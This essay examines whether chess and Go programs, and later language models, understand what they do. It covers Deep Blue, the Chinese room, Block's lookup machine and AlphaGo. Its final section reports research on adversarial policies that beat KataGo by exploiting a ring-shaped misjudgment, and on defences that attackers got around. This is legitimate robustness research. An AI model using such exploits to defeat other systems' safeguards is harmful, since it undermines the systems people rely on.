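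John Searle, who had correctly expected machines to surpass people at chess, did not have to change his view. He told the same reporter that "chess is a trivial game because there's perfect information about it". He argued that every position has an optimal move, so a machine that finds better moves than people do is no more important than a pocket calculator.

Searle's reason is weaker than his forecast. Perfect information guarantees that a best move exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and Shannon's figure of 10¹²⁰ continuations shows how hard finding it is. Deep Blue made good estimates but never solved chess in Searle's sense. Go also has perfect information, yet programs played it badly in 1996, so perfect information can't explain why machines succeeded at chess. Searle also asked whether the computer worried that its wife was bored by the length of the games. He was arguing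 that human intelligence requires consciousness, which no chess result could confirm or refute.

Faced with Shannon's choice, Simon accepted that a machine could think, which Hofstadter and Searle had refused to do. He held that thinking consists of recognizing things and searching selectively, and that Deep Blue did both, though in different proportions from a person. "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", he said. He also admitted that he had failed to see in 1957 that computers would match people through brute force rather than selectivity.

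The admission makes his conclusion less interesting than it sounds. Alpha-beta discards useless moves by comparing numbers, as in the tree above, which a program can do without understanding the position. If this counts as thinking, then Deep Blue thought, and so did the weak programs of the 1960s. That may be a sensible use of the word, but it leaves open whether Deep Blue understood chess.

IBM said on its web pages for the matches that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf, in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, found this astonishing. Game search was one of the oldest topics in the field, and AI researchers of the 1950s had added evaluation functions and alpha-beta to the older mathematics of minimax. If any technique deserves to be called AI, he argued, this one does. He allowed that IBM seemed to be using the term to mean the simulation of human thought, which Deep Blue did not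 attempt. He thought IBM's reasons were commercial, since the term had a bad name by then and IBM regarded the matches as marketing. Deep Blue's own makers rejected the label before the machine had won, whereas people usually attribute the AI effect to wounded human pride.

### What Deep Blue knew about chess

Davis proposed questions, which are more useful than a verdict on whether Deep Blue understood chess. If a bishop is on a black square now, will it ever be on a white one? Is there a position in which either side could give mate if it had the move? What is checkmate? Any beginner can answer the bishop question, but Deep Blue could answer none of them. Davis wrote that it could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality".

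Deep Blue had no language, which partly explains why it couldn't answer "What is checkmate?" but explains less about the other questions. It never moved a bishop to a square of the wrong colour, because its rules for generating moves didn't allow it, but it couldn't use that regularity for anything else. The question about mate concerns all possible positions. Deep Blue could only take one position and return one move, and adding language would not have changed this. It did not understand chess by the test of carrying knowledge to new tasks.

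Others saw a great deal of knowledge in the same machine. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives two opposed accounts of the rematch. Seirawan credits "brute calculating ability", while Simon and Munakata credit the knowledge the team had added since 1996. The machine could now distinguish kinds of position and weigh features differently in each, so that a bishop might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

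There is an arithmetical argument that most of Deep Blue's improvement between its 1996 and 1997 matches against Kasparov came from knowledge. After pruning, searching one move deeper multiplied the machine's work by four or five. Its speed had only doubled, which was enough to search at most half a move deeper (log 2 / log 4). Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched all noticed a change in the quality of its play, more than the extra depth would explain.

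The calculation is sound, but it covers only that one year, not the much larger gains in speed that had brought machines from amateur to grandmaster level. By Simon and Munakata's own figures, Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes available for a move, while a person almost certainly considers no more than a thousand lines. (Their total implies 100 million positions a second, half the usual figure.) Nobody ran a match between the 1997 chips with the 1996 knowledge and the 1996 chips with the 1997 knowledge, and six games against one man are a poor substitute. Simon also had a forty-year professional stake in selective search.

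The disagreement with Davis is mostly about the word "knowledge". Deep Blue stored many facts about chess as weights and tables, but could use them only to choose moves. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, called it "a little bit" intelligent for much the same reason.

Davis thought Hofstadter had been right about something deeper than chess programs. The theme of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is the ability to step outside a system and reason about it from above, and Davis believed Kasparov used this ability to win in 1996, when he worked out where Deep Blue was weak and steered the games there. This is plausible, since Kasparov did adapt his play to machines. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, he recalled saving a game in the 1980s by tricking a computer into accepting a sacrifice that it should have declined. Seirawan's complaint that Kasparov played the rematch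 without understanding Deep Blue's weaknesses also fits Davis's account.

But Davis wrote that his essential point would remain even if the next machine defeated a human opponent's power of abstraction. The match therefore doesn't support that point, since he would have held it whatever the result. His remaining, more general claim was that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable than one who can't, and chess is a poor test of that.

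### The scores

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a digital computer will be champion within ten years | One beat the champion after forty | Aged well in part |
| Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958: a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect | Deep Blue could only choose chess moves | Aged badly |
| Hearst, 1977: programs need a general ability to perceive patterns to match the best players | Deep Blue won without one | Aged badly |
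| Hofstadter, 1979: a program that beats everyone will have general intelligence | It had none | Aged badly |
| Kasparov, 1989: a computer that beats the champion could read the best books | It could not read | Aged badly |
| Marsland, 1991: deeper search makes up for missing knowledge | Search did most of the work, with help from expert knowledge | Aged well |
| Davis, on his own view in 1979: Hofstadter's forecast is far-fetched | The forecast failed, but no record of his view survives from 1979 | Not checkable |
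| Hofstadter, 1996: a machine can bypass deep thinking at chess | Deep Blue won the rematch by search | Aged well |
| Searle, 1996: machines will outplay people because chess has perfect information | They do, for other reasons | Aged well in part |
| Simon, 1996: Deep Blue thinks | True on his definition of thinking | Not checkable |
| IBM, 1997: Deep Blue does not use AI | Its main method came from AI research | Aged badly |
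| Davis, 1996: Deep Blue cannot answer elementary questions about chess | It had no means of doing so | Aged well |
| Davis, 1996: abstraction let Kasparov win | Plausible, but nobody tested it | Not checkable |

All four necessity claims failed, and they came from people who knew a lot about chess, psychology or computing. Hearst's is the clearest example of how this happened. He was right that human experts depend on recognizing patterns and that programs couldn't do it, but he had no reason to think that the human method was the only one. A machine that can examine billions of lines doesn't have to recognize the promising ones the way a person who can consider at most a thousand does.

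### The tests that people proposed next

Once computers had mastered chess, several people proposed other tests to replace it. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting audited. The word "arbitrary" suggests that he didn't expect either test to settle much.

McCarthy also chose Go, where he held that it was "absolutely necessary" to divide a position into parts and analyse them more or less separately before considering how they interact. People do this in chess too, for example with the king's side and the queen's side. Chess programs treat the board as a whole and make up for the waste with speed, but a Go position can offer 361 moves, compared with about 40 in chess. McCarthy also proposed a changed-input test, chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He predicted that people would play it almost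 as well as ordinary chess, while programs of the Deep Blue type would be unable to search deeply. Unlike most critics, he specified in both proposals what a machine would have to do and why the old method should fail.

Hofstadter shifted his claim from chess to music and literature, which he thought require a soul. He now said that chess lacks the "deep emotional qualities" of music. The new claim was soon in doubt, because a program called EMI was composing pieces in the style of Chopin. When Hofstadter lectured at the Eastman School of Music, a pianist played one of these pieces and a little-known Chopin mazurka, and Hofstadter asked the audience which was which. Many of the faculty picked EMI's piece as the real Chopin. A soul is no easier to test for than consciousness, but whether music professors mistake a piece for Chopin's can be tested, and many of them made that mistake about a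 piece by a program without a soul.

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed storytelling as a harder test than chess. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, his 1998 article argued that chess was too easy because it reduces in theory to a series of mathematical operations. He had spent seven years building Brutus.1, a program that wrote very short stories about betrayal. It relied on a formal definition of betrayal that he and a colleague had worked out, and it could not write about revenge or unrequited love. He concluded that computers would never beat human storytellers, even at very short stories, because a compelling story requires an understanding of its characters' inner lives. This new necessity claim has the same structure as Hearst's. It combines a sound observation about how people do the task with a true report of what current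 programs lack, and infers that there is no other way to do it.

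## Whether knowing the mechanism shows that understanding is absent

Many people who denied that Deep Blue was intelligent argued from how it worked: it searched, so it didn't think. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, gave a clear version of the argument in Time magazine in May 1997, when the rematch stood level with one game to play. He expected the machine to win soon if it didn't win this time. His argument starts from the calculator:

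1. People cannot do arithmetic without using their minds.
2. A calculator does arithmetic.
3. A calculator has no mind.
4. So something can do arithmetic without a mind.

Put chess for arithmetic and Deep Blue for the calculator, and the conclusion is that something can play championship chess without a mind.

The argument is valid, but the statement about people only explains why someone might have expected the opposite. The conclusion depends on the premise that the machine has no mind. The calculator example can't support that premise for Deep Blue, because someone may agree that calculators are mindless and still think Deep Blue is different.

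Gelernter therefore needs other support. He points out that Deep Blue doesn't want, fear or enjoy anything. That is true, but it concerns motives and feelings, and a chess teacher who no longer cares about the game can still explain why a move loses. He also calls Deep Blue "just a machine", then concedes that the brain may be a machine too. He says the brain differs in being able to create an "I", because of its material or the way its parts are arranged, but he gives no evidence that a computer could never have the right arrangement. He also quotes the philosopher Paul Ziff, who held that a robot could no more mean what it said than a phonograph record could. But a record plays the same thing whatever anyone says to it, whereas Deep Blue responded to moves that nobody had prepared it for.

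Gelernter doubted that any human behaviour would remain beyond computers' ability to fake, and he thought they might one day write vivid prose. This forecast has held up well, but it also means that nothing a machine did would have made him give up his premise. He was probably right about chess, but the better evidence is Davis's point that Deep Blue couldn't answer a beginner's questions about the game.

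### Unintelligent parts

Drew McDermott disputed the inference from a known mechanism to a lack of intelligence in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written the same month. Commentators were saying that Deep Blue searched "blindly" and so showed no intelligence at all. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to describe it in terms of unintelligent parts, because any intelligent part would itself still need explaining. Each neuron does something simple, but nobody concludes from this that people are stupid. If every intelligent system has unintelligent parts, finding such parts in a machine is no evidence that it lacks intelligence.

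McDermott also asked people how they knew that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second. They usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their brains. He agreed that grandmasters probably don't search as Deep Blue did. But if most of their skill came from comparing the current position with 10,000 they had studied, the right one would simply occur to them, and we would call it insight. If a computer did the same, we would watch it work through the 10,000 entries and call it mechanical.

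This argument rebuts one bad reason for denying that Deep Blue understood chess, but gives no reason to think that it did. McDermott himself objected to calling Deep Blue intelligent because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

That objection is much older than computers. Van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, traces it to Descartes, who proposed telling a person from an automaton by talking to it and by trying it at many different tasks. Deep Blue failed both tests, and couldn't even play checkers. Descartes also predicted that no machine would be able to reply to the meaning of whatever people said to it. That prediction held for more than three centuries until language models refuted it, but his tests were still good ones because a machine could pass them.

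In MIT Technology Review (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett took McDermott's argument further. He wrote that Kasparov's brain is, so far as we know, "a massively parallel search engine" with outstanding rules of thumb for skipping unpromising moves. He argued that saying Kasparov uses insight only means that Kasparov doesn't know how he finds his moves.

The warning about "insight" is sound, but Dennett's description of the brain is less secure. His main support for it is that nobody has proposed another way of getting the work done, and he grants that Kasparov could ignore huge parts of the game tree that Deep Blue had to search. If nobody knows how Kasparov's brain chooses a move, nobody knows that it works like Deep Blue either. Dennett's discussion of a changed-input test is more useful. Bobby Fischer had proposed shuffling the back-row pieces before each game, which makes memorized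 openings almost worthless. The change would hurt whichever player relied more on rote memory, and Dennett didn't claim to know whether that was the person or the computer.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, drew a much more general conclusion from how programs work. He was responding to some researchers' claim that programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers know that he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give such answers too, because they stored a representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

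Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the characters he receives are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. By following the rules, he does everything a computer running them as a program would do, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

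If Searle's argument succeeds, right answers can never prove that a program understands, because someone who understands nothing could produce the same answers by following the same rules. The argument doesn't rule out machines that understand, and it doesn't limit what programs can do. Searle thought that brains are machines that understand, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers might understand too.

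The main reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and that the system as a whole understands the stories. Searle answered that if the man memorized the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

This is less decisive than it seems, because the man who has memorized everything has two separate sets of abilities, and questioning him in English tests only one of them. He can answer in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, but he can't answer in English because he has no idea that there was a customer. Searle objected that the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That describes what the man knows, but the dispute is about whether the system knows more.

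The room does well if judged by its abilities, since it answers questions even about things the stories leave out. Searle argued that it lacks intentionality, the property that makes a thought be about something. He thought adding cameras and limbs wouldn't help, because the cameras would only send the man more symbols. He granted that we would find it rational, even irresistible, to attribute mental states to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we should stop once we learned that it ran a formal program. Learning this wouldn't change the robot's behaviour, so no test of behaviour could show whether he was right.

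### Three predictions from Searle's paper

From the intuitions behind the Chinese room, Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions, which they judged in 2014:

| Prediction | Verdict in 2014 | Verdict now |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical progress on the gap between symbols and their meanings may help people design better AI | Correct | Not checkable |
| Researchers who program with hand-written symbols wrongly credit their machines with understanding, and their approach will not succeed | Correct | Aged well |
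| Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions | Too early to judge | Aged badly |

The reason given for both verdicts of "correct" was the field's move away from hand-written symbols. That move supports the prediction about hand-written symbols. SHRDLU, a program from about 1970, had symbols labelled "red" and "block" and could respond sensibly to an order to pick up a big red block, but the labels gave it no grasp of red things or blocks in general. The systems that now hold conversations learned from text instead. But the move doesn't vindicate Searle's Chinese room argument, because that argument applies to learned programs as much as to hand-written ones.

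The move is poor evidence that philosophy helped. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) traces language models partly to a 1950s proposal in linguistics that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words around it, and mentions Wittgenstein's influence on that proposal. So philosophy may have helped a little, but it did so decades before Searle's paper. In any case, the claim that philosophy "may help" is so weak that no outcome could contradict it.

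For the prediction about brain-like components, Armstrong and colleagues imagined two teams trying to pass the Turing test, one programming ordinary computers and the other building with brain-like parts. Ordinary computers passed it first. Neural networks are programs that run on ordinary chips, and Searle had said that even a program simulating every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker would understand nothing. A generous reader could still count them as brain-like, since the brain inspired their design. In the prediction's defence, other things were never equal, because nobody gave a team with brain-like parts the same resources.

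### A machine that looks everything up

Some mechanisms are evidence that a machine lacks understanding, even though unintelligent parts alone prove nothing. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one such mechanism in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Suppose that a huge team writes down every one in which one party's replies are sensible, and stores the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second line. After the judge's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine could converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, yet Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the team thought of every clever remark it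 makes.

He compared it with a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones plays Black on one board and White on the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Once we know this, his results are no evidence that he is good at chess.

If Block is right, a machine could reply sensibly to everything a judge might say and still not be intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces its replies. This conclusion is much narrower than Searle's, since it counts against only one kind of process. Block expected that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

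The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. By Block's own calculation, if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

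When we judge real machines, though, the size of the list matters. A machine that replies sensibly across a wide and unpredictable range of subjects can't be taking every reply from a list, because no list could be long enough. Performance is therefore evidence about the mechanism, but it is weak evidence if the test is short or its items are familiar, since a small list and some tricks may then be enough to pass. Block's example is Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, which responded to the word "father" with stock remarks about fathers and fooled many people in short conversations. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a 2005 reply to Block, argues that even the lack of intelligence in Block's list machine shows in its use of language, not in its inner workings.

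*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. One system predicts how far an object falls in a given time by looking up past observations in a table, and gets 83% of a test right. Another uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. The first system scores higher, but it has no answer for a time that isn't in the table, while the second can still calculate an approximate one. Here, knowing the mechanism helps the tester choose which changed case to try.

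### "It only predicts text"

Language models have revived the argument from mechanism. Critics argue that because training only teaches a model to predict text, the model cannot understand anything. Millière and Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony, because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. The argument assumes that a system that predicts text cannot also do what understanding requires, and that assumption needs evidence.

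They take Block's machine as the hypothesis to refute, and do not conclude that language models understand. They have good reason to take the hypothesis seriously, because networks can memorize millions of examples with random labels, where there is no principle to learn, and a model's training text may include the test questions. They also replace "understanding" with semantic competence, which is the ability to relate words to other words, as in defining and paraphrasing, and to relate words to things, as in recognizing a chair. They find good evidence of the first ability in language models and call the second more controversial. Stevan Harnad had raised the problem of relating words to things in 1990. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells it, a system that defines symbols only by other symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

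*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) adds that we can infer very little about what a model will be able to do from the fact that "it only predicts the next word". To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model might reason or might repeat a familiar pattern. Both count as predicting the next word, so we can't infer from that description whether the model will cope with an unfamiliar argument. The paper allows an exception for reports of conscious experience. A model that has learned from human writing would describe feelings whether or not it had any, because people describe theirs. Its training therefore fully explains why it reports pain, but not how it draws a correct inference.

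They are also cautious about failures. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models kept giving this answer even in a rewritten version where the mother dies in the crash. But people make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah's Ark. This is a good reason not to judge a system by one item, but it doesn't excuse a system that generally fails on changed cases.

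*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares training with evolution, which favours only survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. A simple objective can therefore produce complicated inner workings, which researchers have begun to trace. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found that it had first identified the state as Texas and then the capital as Austin. Knowledge of a mechanism can therefore also be evidence that a system understands, although this tracing method works on only some prompts. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep learning systems often do contain internal models adequate for understanding, but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

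### Which objections a test could settle

Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish accounts on which understanding consists of abilities or internal models from further requirements about a system's history or its experience. The objections to machine understanding divide in much the same way:

| Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The system is narrow | Success at many unrelated tasks |
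| It cannot transfer what it knows | Right answers to new kinds of question about the same subject |
| It fails on changed cases | Success on changed-input tests that people also pass |
| It retrieves stored answers | Success on items that nobody could have stored |
| It has no internal model of the subject | Probes that find one, and experiments showing that the system uses it |
| It did not learn language by communicating with people | No performance |
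| It is only running a program | No performance |
| It has no conscious experience | No performance |

Gelernter's remark that Deep Blue wanted nothing could belong to either group. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that a desire may be just an internal state with the right content and effects on behaviour, and researchers can look for such a state. But whether a machine feels a desire is as hard to test as any other question about its experience.

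## Go: learned evaluation, search and the strategies that beat it

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue won its rematch, the New York Times published *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* by the science writer George Johnson. The ancient game was Go, which Saffo and McCarthy had also suggested as a successor to chess. Johnson wrote that a computer could play "a decent game of Go" only if it could recognise subtle patterns and draw on the intuitive knowledge that is "the hallmark of human intelligence". If a computer ever beat a human champion, he wrote, it would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". He revisited these claims in a 2016 article carried by the Deccan Herald.

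He also quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Hut said it might take even longer. He thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every program of the time after a few months of practice.

Some Go programmers also expected to learn more about the mind from Go than they had from chess. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, said in The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) that writing a strong Go program would teach people more about "making computers think like people" than writing a strong chess program.

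### Why alpha-beta failed

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

According to *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), a Go position can offer more than 250 possible moves, and a game lasts about 350 moves. In chess, the figures are roughly 40 and 50. Even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search has to score about 2 × 250⁵ positions, or two trillion, to look ten moves ahead in Go. At Deep Blue's speed, that would take nearly three hours, compared with about a second for the same search in chess.

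Evaluation is the bigger problem. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not be settled until a hundred moves later. Nobody knew how to write a simple formula for that value.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had built Deep Blue, thought speed might be enough anyway. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* describes his plan to attack Go in the same way as chess. insideHPC's *Honestly, is nothing sacred?* (2007) quotes his IEEE Spectrum article, where he gives his "gut feeling" that a trillion positions a second would be enough for play at the highest level. That speed would cut the ten-move search above to two seconds. Hsu, who had already been right about chess, made this dispensability claim nine years before the event.

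### Random games in place of judgment

Around 2005 researchers found a way to do without an evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search, in its basic form, needs only the rules of the game. It repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow promising moves down the tree to a position at its edge.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Add the win or loss to the record of every position on the path, and forget the random moves.
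4. Add one new position to the tree.

If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and those after move B only 54%, A is probably better. The search tree grows unevenly, because the program spends most of its time on moves that have done well and some on moves it has hardly tried. When the search ends, it chooses a move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 games over one with 7 wins in 10, because ten games are very little evidence.

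In 2009 Fuego, a program developed by Schaeffer, Müller and others, used this method to beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, on a small 9-by-9 board. By 2014 the best programs played like very strong amateurs on the full board. Schaeffer and colleagues called the method "intelligence-free artificial intelligence" and expected that randomness with "a dash of knowledge" would eventually match the grandmasters.

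They wrote this in July 2014, when the best programs still needed a four-stone head start to beat a top professional. Krašovec's "always" is therefore wrong even for Go, his main example.

The same programs are evidence against part of what Johnson wrote. They reached a strong amateur level, which most people would call decent, using random games and, in some cases, a small library of 3-by-3 patterns. These methods involve pattern recognition of a sort, but hardly intuition.

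### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and brought back evaluation, this time done by neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described two kinds of network.

The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. Google DeepMind first trained it on millions of moves from human games, making the move the person had played more probable. Then it played against versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more probable. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Google DeepMind trained it on positions from self-play games, each labelled with the winner.

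Robohub's *Google’s Go-playing AI system beat Korean grandmaster 4 out of 5 games* explains that the policy network reduces the number of moves to search, and that the value network saves the program from playing every line to the end. The 2016 version of AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game.

At each position on its way down the tree, the program picks the move with the highest score:

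score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the probability the policy network assigns to it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for a move with a high P that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

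Take a position with three legal moves and 100 visits so far, with c set to 1 (the numbers are invented):

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus for neglect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 76 | 0.078 | 0.678 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.150 | 0.680 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.167 | 0.467 |

The search tries B, although A has the better average. Suppose the new position it reaches is worth only 0.40. B's average falls to 0.524 and its bonus to 0.144, for a score of 0.667, so the search visits A next. It rarely visits C, because C's results have been poor and the policy network gave it a low probability from the start. After many thousands of these steps, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

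In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. The AlphaGo paper reports an earlier win over a professional, which its abstract describes as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away".

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random play and learned only from games against itself instead of human games. It also dropped AlphaGo's simulated games and handmade descriptions of the board, and merged the two networks into one. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee, so whatever AlphaGo had in place of intuition could be learned without copying people.

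Self-play works because the search finds better moves than the network does alone. Training adjusts the network to predict the move the search chose and the winner of the game. The improved network makes the next search better. But the network learns only about the kinds of position that occur in its own games.

### The verdicts of 2016

Hut conceded at once, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction". Johnson wrote that his own claim about a sign "doesn't seem so true anymore". He had a reason for changing his mind, although the change resembles the AI effect, as Hofstadter's did on chess. He quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that AlphaGo could not generalise even to similar games with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few. Anyone could have named these failures of transfer beforehand as things to check.

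During the match, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made the most general claim that understanding is dispensable. In Brown CS's *Michael Littman Comments On Google’s AlphaGo Program In TechCrunch* (2016), he says that people can build a machine to do better at any computational challenge that is "sufficiently well defined". He repeated the point after the match in Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*. Go is clearly well defined, but for other tasks the claim needs an independent test of what counts as well defined. Otherwise, any failure can be explained by saying the task wasn't well defined.

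Others drew conclusions that the match could not support. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* called the result "a decisive step on the road to overtaking the natural variety" of intelligence. Jean-Christophe Baillie, the founder of the company Novaquark, argued in Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI* (2017) that "there is no AI without robotics", an objection that no game of Go could have settled. Ryan Calo, a law professor, had told The Irish Times in January 2016 that AlphaGo's play was "not really human-level understanding", but nobody had a good test of that until six years later.

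### A weak player that beats the strongest program

KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and is far stronger than any human player in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that would work against KataGo in particular. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched more.

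The first adversary exploited a technicality. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules still favoured the adversary. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding such passes, then trained again, and the new adversary found a real weakness in how KataGo judges positions. It won at these rates against the unmodified program:

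| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits can take over an hour per move. More search clearly helps, but it doesn't eliminate the vulnerability.

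The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes him as an amateur player. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

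### What the network takes a group to be

David Wu, who wrote KataGo, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer information travels only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, such a network could pass running totals along the stones. A stone that gets a count of three from its eastern neighbour, and has one liberty of its own, passes four to the west. This gives the right answer for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the totals can keep circulating and count the same liberties again, so that a group about to die looks safe.

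Two kinds of evidence support Wu's account. When he edited positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was similar up to layer 25 but differed sharply in a few places in layer 26. This evidence shows that the misjudgment depends on the ring, but not that double counting causes it. Wu put his confidence in the general account at a little over 70%.

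He also estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. A rule that fails only on such rings is therefore right in almost every training game, so training does little to replace it with the correct, more complicated one. Ten years of ordinary matches would probably not have exposed this shortcut.

If examples were all that was missing, adding them should have cured the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, training a new attacker against each:

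| Defence | Win rate of a ring attack when the defender used 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Starting some training games from handmade ring positions | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in their training. KataGo's developer had begun adding ring positions in December 2022, and the retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary. The new attackers won with rings of another size, or with different stones inside. People find these variations minor and no harder to defend against. One attacker also found a trick without a ring, in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing.

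The transformer result bears on Wu's explanation because a transformer can relate distant points on the board directly, without passing counts from neighbour to neighbour, yet it was still vulnerable to the ring. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause. The rarity of rings in self-play remains a good candidate, as Tseng and colleagues also suggest.

So these networks had learned only an approximation of a concept that beginners pick up in their first lesson, that of a connected group with a certain number of liberties. The approximation was right for nearly every shape that comes up, and the extra training corrected it for some others. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one attacker won 81% of its games against a defender using 512 visits, but only 4% when the defender used 4,096.

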